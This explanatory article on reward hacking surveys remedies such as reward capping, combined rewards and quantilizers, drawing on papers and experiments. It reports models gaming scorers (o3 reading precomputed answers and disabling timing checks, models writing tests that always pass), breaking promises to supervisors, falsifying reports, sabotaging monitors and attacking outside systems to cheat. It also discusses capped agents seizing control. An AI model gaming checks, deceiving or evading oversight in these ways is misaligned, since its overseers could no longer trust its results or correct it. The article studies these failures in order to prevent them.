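# Rob Miles on reward hacking: capping rewards, combining them and training them in advance

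## The video, the paper behind it and the problem of reward hacking

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a range of cases. In one, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race. In another, AI agents attacked other companies' computer systems in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

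Ten years before those attacks, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote for other machine learning researchers. Rob Miles presented the paper to a wider public in a nine-minute episode on the YouTube channel Computerphile, which aired on 16 June 2017, according to TheTVDB's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020). Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021) introduces Miles as a science communicator who focuses on AI safety. He then covered the paper's problems in more detail in a series of his own videos. Part 4, also from 2017, is titled "What Can We Do About Reward Hacking?"

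### How a reward gets hacked

In *Reward Hacking*, a set of university lecture slides, Hasegawa-Johnson explains that a reinforcement learning algorithm must learn to maximise its expected reward in an environment. The system that chooses the actions is the agent. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and the reward function turns what happens into a number. The agent tries actions without being shown the right one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Designers care about a true objective, such as a clean office, but sensors can rarely measure it, so designers usually have to use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in.

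Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot could scrub the floor, or it could close its eyes and collect the full reward immediately. It could also cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who would point out new messes. If the designers instead reward it for each mess it cleans up, it may start making messes. None of these behaviors is a malfunction, and in training, closing its eyes is a strategy like any other. In principle, one can always write a reward function of the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves such complicated dependencies over long stretches of time that nobody could use it in practice.

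The paper traces such failures to six causes: goals that the agent can only partly observe, the complexity of agents (which creates more exploitable bugs), rewards that refer to abstract concepts, Goodhart's law, feedback loops, and the need to compute rewards somewhere in the physical world, where an agent might tamper with them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if an office gets cleaner in proportion to the bleach a robot uses, and the designers therefore reward bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. The paper looks for general causes so that designers can learn from one bad reward when they design the next, rather than treating each as an isolated mistake.

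"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then proposes ten remedies, which it describes as preliminary: adversarial reward functions, model lookahead, adversarial blinding (keeping the agent from learning how its reward arises), careful engineering, reward capping, counterexample resistance (hardening learned components against inputs that fool them), multiple rewards, reward pretraining, variable indifference (steering the optimisation away from chosen parts of the world) and trip wires (planted weaknesses that raise an alarm when the agent exploits them). Capping, multiple rewards and pretraining are among the easiest to state. With capping, designers set a ceiling on the reward; with multiple rewards, they score the same behaviour in several ways; and with pretraining, they train the reward function beforehand and then freeze it.

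Adversarial reward functions and model lookahead are more ambitious. An ordinary reward function is a fixed target that a capable agent can probe throughout training. Amodei and colleagues suggest making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations which the trained system rates highly and a human would rate low. The checking agent has to be more powerful than the trained one, in a sense they admit is subtle. Model lookahead applies to agents that plan by predicting where their actions lead. The designers base the reward on the predicted future, so that the agent is penalized for planning to overwrite its reward function before it can do so. Once overwritten, the function would give high reward to anything the agent did. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once on it but still does not want to become an addict.

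### The incentive test

Miles is reported to have concluded that simple remedies limit extreme hacks but leave the agent's incentives unchanged. Amodei and colleagues concede this about capping, which does not stop the agent from closing its eyes. The conclusion suggests a test for any remedy. If a hack still has at least as high an expected reward as honest work once the remedy is in place, the incentive to hack remains.

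To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the robot earns one point for every minute of a one-hour shift in which its camera shows no mess, and honest cleaning takes twenty minutes. Honest work then earns 40 points and covering the camera earns 60. Now suppose a supervisor checks at random and cancels the hour's points if the camera is covered. If the robot is caught with probability p, the hack earns 60(1 − p) points on average. At p = 1/4 that is 45 points, a quarter less than before but still more than cleaning earns. Honest work earns more only when p is above 1/3. A remedy can therefore make hacking much less rewarding and still fail the test.

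Penalties on detected cheating have this problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, discusses running a monitor over a model's work and subtracting reward whenever it catches a hack. This lowers the value of the hacks the monitor can catch but not of subtler ones, so METR expects training to shift towards those. METR prefers using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and then patching them. Patching has limits too. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the team's agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

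### The objection that reward is not a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not become something the trained system pursues. On this account, it is a mistake to treat reward as an incentive, which assumes that an agent responds to it roughly as an employee responds to a bonus.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it drops trash into a can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, and the button press strengthens that processing. If the robot later works out that the button is what updates it, it still has no evident reason to press the button, because it has never made a decision for the button's sake that could have been reinforced. It would even have a reason to avoid the button. If training has shaped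 it to get the trash put away, pressing the button would reshape it into a system that no longer does that.

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it won't necessarily produce systems that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, for example, training for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on genes, but the humans it produced mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy, but Turner thinks their conditions fail badly in the real world, where an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

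The claim is narrower than the essay's title. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward, and he denies that training will generally produce such agents. A later note restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan through a model of the world. The essay also allows that a very broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. It does not analyse language models that go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and this gap has come to matter a good deal. Unlike the trash robot, which starts with no notion of reward, a language model has absorbed many texts about rewards, graders and training before it receives its first reward,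 so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has.

How much of the incentive test survives? A small calculation helps. Take a policy that hacks with probability p and works honestly otherwise, and let H and W be the average rewards of hacking and of honest work. Expected reward is pH + (1 − p)W. If p depends on a single adjustable parameter through the usual logistic curve, the slope of expected reward in that parameter is

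p(1 − p)(H − W),

and policy-gradient training moves the parameter in proportion to this slope. The factor H − W is the incentive. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost never tries the hack, which is Turner's point in symbols: reward cannot reinforce a button press that never happens. But once the hack does turn up in training and H is larger than W, training makes it more common, whether or not anything in the system is after reward. If H equals W the slope is zero and training applies no pressure against the hack, which is why the test counts a tie as a failure.

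So the test holds up as a claim about which behaviour training will strengthen, but finding out what a trained system then pursues on its own requires evidence about actual models.

### What recent models do

Older hacks were mostly accidental. The boat, for example, had no concept of a race. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent language models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then deliberately act against the intent of the task.

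METR's tests of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, contain some of the clearest cases. In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine to run on a graphics chip. The scoring program would time the routine and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3's code searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such a plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

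Asking o3 not to hack did little to stop it. METR ran another task twenty times with each of several prompt wordings, and Rogero reproduces the rates. The model planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when told "Please do not cheat", 70% when told "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. These differences amount to only a few runs each, so the 95% does not show that the request backfired.

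The rates also varied by task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broad suite of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, it eventually hacked in every run. METR says this difference may be because the RE-Bench tasks were harder and the model could see the whole scoring function. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well and could also have cheated, but METR knows of only one who did anything comparable. It adds that humans have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions use them.

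These results are weaker evidence against Turner than they might seem. The models receive no reward during METR's tests, as METR points out, so whatever drives the hacking is a disposition left over from training. A habit of looking for holes in the scorer, reinforced in training because it earned reward, would produce the same results. The ten "no" answers from o3 show that it can recognise a hack as unwanted when asked, but not that it hacked for the sake of reward.

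Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. A model that follows its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two. Both copies then faced a coding job that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though they could finish the job only by using it.

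A late checkpoint from an o3 training run without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint from the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, and in matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's supposed preference influenced the model more as training went on, while the model's choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase in the grader's influence was small and the evidence for it was mixed.

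This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Turner, that thoughts about reward play little part in what trained models do. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt Turner's narrower claim, though it does not refute it. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, pleasing the grader meant keeping the promise and leaving the task unfinished, and the checkpoint mostly did so. That resembles choosing reward over the task. But the result comes from one model on two tests of honesty, and Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. In one transcript, the model more plainly chose the grader over the task. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. However, Højmark and colleagues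 picked that example by hand, so it does not show how often this happens.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that a model may hack from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward, and that a reward-seeker may behave well. Still, training a model to hack seems to make it seek reward more. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained two models to hack, and on one style preference their average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. If this holds more widely, a remedy that lets hacks through during training may help to produce agents that are literally motivated by reward, as talk of incentives implies.

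According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to hack went on to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research at drastically higher rates. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. By the incentive test this should achieve nothing, because a hack still earns the same reward. Rogero's explanation is that the model is now following instructions when it hacks, so training no longer strengthens the habit of going against them. That is much the kind of effect Turner's account would predict. Researchers do not understand well why the technique works, and later work has found gaps in it, so the case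 is weak evidence for any theory. It does suggest that a remedy can limit what a model learns from hacking without changing the incentive to hack.

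## Capping the maximum reward

Reward capping replaces the reward R with

R′ = min(R, c),

where c is a ceiling that the designers choose. Results that would have scored above the ceiling now score exactly c, and everything below it stays as it was. Amodei and colleagues think this may be enough in some cases, because it takes away the appeal of strategies that rarely work but pay enormously when they do.

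Suppose the robot earns 10 points for honest cleaning. Its software also has a bug worth 1,000,000 points, but an attempt to exploit it works only once in a thousand tries and otherwise earns nothing. Without a cap, an attempt earns 1,000 points on average, a hundred times as much as cleaning. With a cap of 10 points, it earns an average of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The robot can also earn 10 points by closing its eyes, with or without the cap. The cap therefore removes the incentive to exploit the bug, but it fails the incentive test because closing its eyes still earns the robot as much as cleaning.

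More generally, under a cap of c, a hack that succeeds with probability q and otherwise gets no reward is worth at most qc. It beats honest work worth W only if q is greater than W/c. Any cap below 10,000 would have made the software exploit worth less than honest cleaning, so the designers have a lot of room for error in that case. But no cap makes honest cleaning worth more than a hack that always works. Lowering the cap below 10 reduces the reward for both by the same amount.

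### Per step or in total

Amodei and colleagues add that designers might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each step. In a task of 1,000 steps with a cap of 1 per step, a hack that scores 1 at every step stays within the cap but earns 1,000 points, ten times the 100 points that honest work earns at 0.1 per step.

Lowering the cap to 0.1 per step would make honest work and the hack yield the same total, but only if the reward for honest work is spread evenly across steps. If the robot instead gets 10 points each time it finishes a room, and finishes one every hundred steps, the lower cap cuts its total for honest work from 100 points to 1, while the hack still yields 100. A cap of 100 on the total avoids this, since it doesn't matter when the points arrive.

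Even then, the hack only ties with the honest robot, and it reaches the 100-point cap in 100 steps instead of 1,000. Many training algorithms discount later rewards, which makes the hack score higher. With a discount of 1% per step, the hack's 100 points are worth about 63 at the start of the task, while the honest robot's 100 points, earned at 0.1 per step, are worth about 10.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a reward with a built-in limit on its total. Agents in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, they earned reward for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. This second reward was, at each step, the fall in "drive", the sum of the squared needs. Over an episode, these falls add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no behavior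 could earn more from it than the starting drive of 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. They learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another grid task, they learned the task in none of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

This is surprising because an agent could get more reward by finishing the task than by abandoning it. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75 in total, the most an agent could get without finishing. The best strategy used the reset once or twice and also finished the task. The agents' policies stayed close to random, so they did not become expert at pressing the button either.

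Part of the reason may be that the agent resets its needs before they have grown much. An agent choosing at random among seven actions resets them about every seven steps. At the slower of the two growth rates Metoyer used, its need to pick things up has barely begun to grow when it finds the key, so the pickup gives a reward of a few thousandths of a point instead of at least 0.25. That leaves little of the reward meant to guide the agent towards the door. This can't be the full explanation, because agents trained on the task reward alone did better, solving the task in 11 of 20 runs against 1 of 20 with the resettable needs.

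Deducting 0.1 points per reset restored the task in every run, while deducting 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. These are tiny agents in a toy world, but the results show that the incentive test can be too lenient. An easy source of reward may keep training from finding honest work, even when honest work has the higher expected reward.

### Certainty has no cap

Capping rewards raises a different worry when a planning agent can reach the cap. On Clearer Thinking in 2021, Miles gave the example of an AI that wants money in a bank account but gets no extra benefit beyond a million dollars. Many plans reach a million, and the cap doesn't make the AI prefer honest ones to hacking the bank or taking out a giant loan. Miles also said that "there's no cap on the available certainty", so an AI that maximises expected utility won't settle for a plan that will probably work.

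If the reward is capped at 10 and failure earns nothing, an honest plan that reaches the cap with probability 0.95 has an expected reward of 9.5. A plan that reaches it with probability 0.999 has an expected reward of 9.99, so the agent prefers it, even if the extra reliability comes from taking control of whatever might interfere. Miles gives two milder examples. The agent might overshoot wildly, since a plan expected to yield between a billion and a trillion dollars is very likely to yield at least a million. Or it might build more and more machinery to check that the money is there, because each check removes a little doubt.

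A cap removes much of the danger as long as drastic plans are unreliable. An uncapped agent might accept a 1% chance of seizing control if the reward were large enough. A capped agent with an honest plan that works 95% of the time would turn down a takeover that works 90% of the time. It would also be easier to deter, because a takeover could gain it at most 0.5 points over the honest plan, and a modest penalty could outweigh that. Greater ability could make a capped agent more or less dangerous, since it makes both takeovers and honest plans more reliable. A cap doesn't guarantee safety, but that doesn't mean a capped agent is as dangerous as an uncapped one.

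The scenario also involves an idealised agent that weighs every plan by its expected reward. Miles calls the scenario a thought experiment and says nothing in the real world behaves exactly like this agent. He is concerned that these problems grow as real systems come closer to the ideal.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

If maximising causes the trouble, designers could change how the agent chooses plans instead of how it is rewarded. Miles has made videos about two such designs. One is the satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 9, the agent can accept the honest plan worth 9.5 without looking further. But the plan worth 9.99 also qualifies, and the rule doesn't favor the honest one.

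*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, also objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be a very effective way to reach a threshold. This objection is weaker than it may sound, because building a maximiser is only one of many acceptable plans, and the satisficer has no particular reason to pick it unless it is also the easiest to find.

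The announcement presents a 2016 workshop paper in which Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the institute, proposed the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base distribution's relative weights. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

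This gives a guarantee that a cap can't. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. If γ(a) is the base probability of action a and C(a) ≥ 0 is the harm it does, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)C(a).

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If a human would take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000, however high its utility. A maximiser would take it every time if it had the highest utility. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

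The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Suppose one human cleaner in a hundred would cover the camera, and that this scores higher than anything else. The top 1% of actions then consists entirely of covering the camera, so a 0.01-quantilizer always does it, and a 0.1-quantilizer does it one time in ten. Quantilizing therefore protects against bizarre hacks much better than common ones. Like capping, it has the most trouble with easy deceptions such as covering the camera.

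Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repeated decisions could compound the risk. With q = 0.1, each decision can make a harmful choice ten times as likely, so three decisions in a row can make a harmful sequence a thousand times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, but raises doubts about the safety this gains.

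### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Developers have tried bounded rewards on language models, mostly where the reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to give each answer a score. These scores have no natural maximum. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method they call Preference As Reward. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each prompt, they compare the score r of the model's answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer, which the model's starting version wrote, and use

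r_RL = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

as the reward. This is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. On a common model of preferences, it equals the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference.

Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. An answer that ties with the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 2 points above it earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 points above earns 0.993. Going from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.007, so the model has little to gain from raising its score further. But unlike a hard cap, the function never becomes completely flat, so a hack that reliably scores higher than an honest answer still gets a higher reward, though by a smaller margin.

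In their main test, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Metoyer also used. After one pass through the data, they compared each trained model with the starting version on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges which of two answers is better. The model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of its comparisons after adjustment for answer length, and the one trained with Preference As Reward won 70.8%. Training on raw scores more than doubled the average length of the model's answers. In another experiment, a model trained on raw scores was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

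Capping the raw score at 5 also reduced hacking. However, clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%, probably because the limits rose with the scores. Rescaling each score by the lowest and highest seen so far gave a win rate of 67%, nearly as good as the logistic function, so the exact curve may matter less than the theory suggests.

Part of the evidence supports crediting these gains to the removal of extreme scores. The reward model's preferences tracked the judge's verdicts up to a preference of about 0.8, and less well above it. On the logistic curve, a preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score just 1.4 points above the reference, so the unreliable region starts well before scores look extreme.

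Much of the gain seems to come from steadier training, though. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. With raw scores, the larger Gemma2-9B first hacked the reward model, and then both its score and its win rate collapsed. The collapse was a breakdown in training rather than a hack, since the model was no longer getting the reward. Preference As Reward prevented this collapse.

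GRPO doesn't get this benefit from a bound, because it has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward model's score kept rising. Under Preference As Reward, the win rate also fell as the score rose, but it ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not hack noticeably, raw scores gave a slightly higher win rate, 84% against 81%. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which may enlarge again the differences that the logistic function had shrunk.

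Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the win rate of the best version saved during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so developers need less luck to stop training at the right time.

Later work has found problems with setting a cap. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a hard cap reduced hacking but gave excellent answers the same reward as acceptable ones, and sometimes produced worse results than no cap. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that training towards one ceiling for all prompts can itself cause hacking, because the highest achievable reward differs between prompts. If the best honest answer to a prompt scores 6 and the target is 10, only an exploit can close the gap. Comparing each answer with a reference for the same prompt, as Fu and colleagues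 do, should ease this problem, and in their tests a single reference was enough.

Many current models train on rewards that already have a cap. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from preference-based reward models to verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer. *Knapsack RL* (2025) describes the usual version, which pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. No exploit can earn a million points under this scheme, but a model can still earn the full reward through the equivalent of closing its eyes.

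*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives an example from coding tasks, where a model could earn the same maximum reward as for a correct solution by defining its own test function that always passed. After the model discovered this hack in training, 49.8% of its responses combined it with an incorrect solution when the system prompt matched the one from training. The hack earns no more than a correct solution, but an honest attempt can fail. If the maximum reward is 1 and a model can solve a problem 30% of the time, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 and faking the test earns 1, so the incentive to hack is greatest on the hardest problems. A regularisation method suppressed the hacking without changing the reward, apparently because the model tried the hack less often in training, so there were fewer chances to reinforce it.

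## Combining several reward functions

When several reward functions are combined, a hack has to work on more than one of them. A cleaning robot that covers its camera gets as much reward as one that cleans, however low the reward is capped. If a second camera on the ceiling also counted messes, covering the first would no longer be enough. Amodei and colleagues suggest two forms of this approach.

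Designers can combine reward functions by building the same mathematical function in several physical forms, such as two cameras that both count messes. If a dirty lens, a software bug or tampering affects one camera, the other still gives the right count. But this doesn't help if the function itself is badly chosen. A robot rewarded for using bleach can earn reward by pouring it down the drain, even if three meters measure the amount accurately.

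In the other form, designers use different proxies for the same goal, such as visible mess, dust in the air and complaints from staff. Pouring away bleach doesn't reduce dust or complaints, so adding these two proxies makes it less rewarding. Different proxies can also catch a faulty sensor, as long as they don't all depend on the same hardware. But each proxy also brings its own loopholes.

### Ways to combine the scores

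Amodei and colleagues mention taking the average, the minimum or a quantile, such as the median. A designer could also subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, so that disagreement between scorers lowers the reward. The table applies these rules to invented scores from three scorers.

| Behavior | Scores | Average | Median | Minimum | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
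| Honest work | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hack that fools one scorer | 20, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Hack that exploits a shared flaw | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Excellent work, one faulty scorer | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 9 | 1 | 2.6 |

The hack that fools one scorer beats honest work 8 to 6 under the average but loses under the other three rules. However, the median would fail if the hack fooled two scorers, and the last rule rejects this hack only if it subtracts at least about 0.24 standard deviations. Capping each score at 10 before averaging would also work, because it would lower the hack's average to 4.7.

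No rule for combining reward functions stops a hack that exploits a flaw they all share. The hack scores higher than honest work on every function, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that some bad behaviors may affect all the reward functions in a correlated way.

Taking the minimum also means that one faulty scorer can lower the reward for good work. In the last row, excellent work earns less than ordinary honest work. Adding scorers makes this more likely. If each of five scorers independently marks down good work by mistake 5% of the time, at least one of them does so 23% of the time.

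### Groups of reward models

Early tests on language models used ensembles, or groups of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. A much larger reward model, standing in for the true objective, labelled the training data and later scored the results. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores, which were the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

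The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes up to 12,500 answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Groups of reward models raised the final true score over a single reward model's by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Taking the minimum lets any one reward model veto an answer, but it always did at least as well as using a single model.

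Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

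Varying the pretraining therefore improved the group. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by five reward models with different pretraining beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% for a group with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3% for single models. These figures may be too high because a larger reward model trained on the same data picked the winners, but a judge without that training also favored the groups. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum reward generally worked worse than the other rules, though the differences were small.

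Taking a minimum or median also requires the reward models to share a common scale. Human comparisons only determine the difference between two answers' scores, so each model's scores could be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. The minimum might then come from whichever model has the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulled the scores of each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

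Even so, five hacks got past every reward function in the group. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with about half of the model's answers after training against the group. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for errors.

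Some of these hacks exaggerate a slight preference in the data for somewhat longer summaries. A preference in the data can't explain the lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about examples similar to their training data, but may all make the same mistake about very different ones. Training can push a policy towards those very different outputs.

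### Judges from different families

Reward models with the same design and data are likely to share flaws, so combining models from different developers might work better. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on school maths problems. Its four evaluators were the model being trained (Qwen3-4B-Base) and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. A single probability near zero lowers this reward much more sharply than it would lower a plain average.

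With several evaluators, as with one, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. The model had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, and helped more than adding three evaluators.

Two studies of judge panels help to explain this. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

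n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than 2.6, however large. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

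More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A panel of six frontier models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

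These panels judged fixed sets of answers. Training is a harder test because it reinforces whatever the judges approve. A single error shared by all the judges may be enough to let a model hack the reward, even if their other errors are independent.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a faulty reward depends less on how often it is wrong than on whether the policy can trigger the error. In one experiment it describes, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final maths score only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. But when a loophole of this kind worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

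That last result is encouraging for combining rewards, because a second scorer that catches a hack only some of the time may be enough to stop the model from learning it. However, Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet tested in training the methods that allow for correlated errors when combining judges.

### Different proxies and rubrics

Using different proxies can create a new problem. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for correctness, format and length. Within five training steps, the model learned to write short, well-formatted but wrong answers, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the correctness score fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

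None of the three rewards was faulty, and a correct answer that also met the other two requirements would have earned 3 points instead of 2. But if a weak model is right only a quarter of the time and its longer reasoning loses it the length reward, trying to solve the problem earns 1.25 points on average. Using the minimum of the three rewards would give the short wrong answers nothing, but it would also give nothing to a correct answer in the wrong format, so the model would have little to learn from early on.

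Yuan and colleagues instead adjusted the weights during training, giving more to rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving. Across three maths benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 56% accuracy before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% with adaptive weights. Its format score was lower with adaptive weights, at 70% instead of 94%.

Rubrics extend this idea by listing many criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. But a single judge usually applies all the criteria, so a flaw in that judge can affect every score.

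Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical questions by comparing the training judge with three frontier models. They looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had gained credit since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

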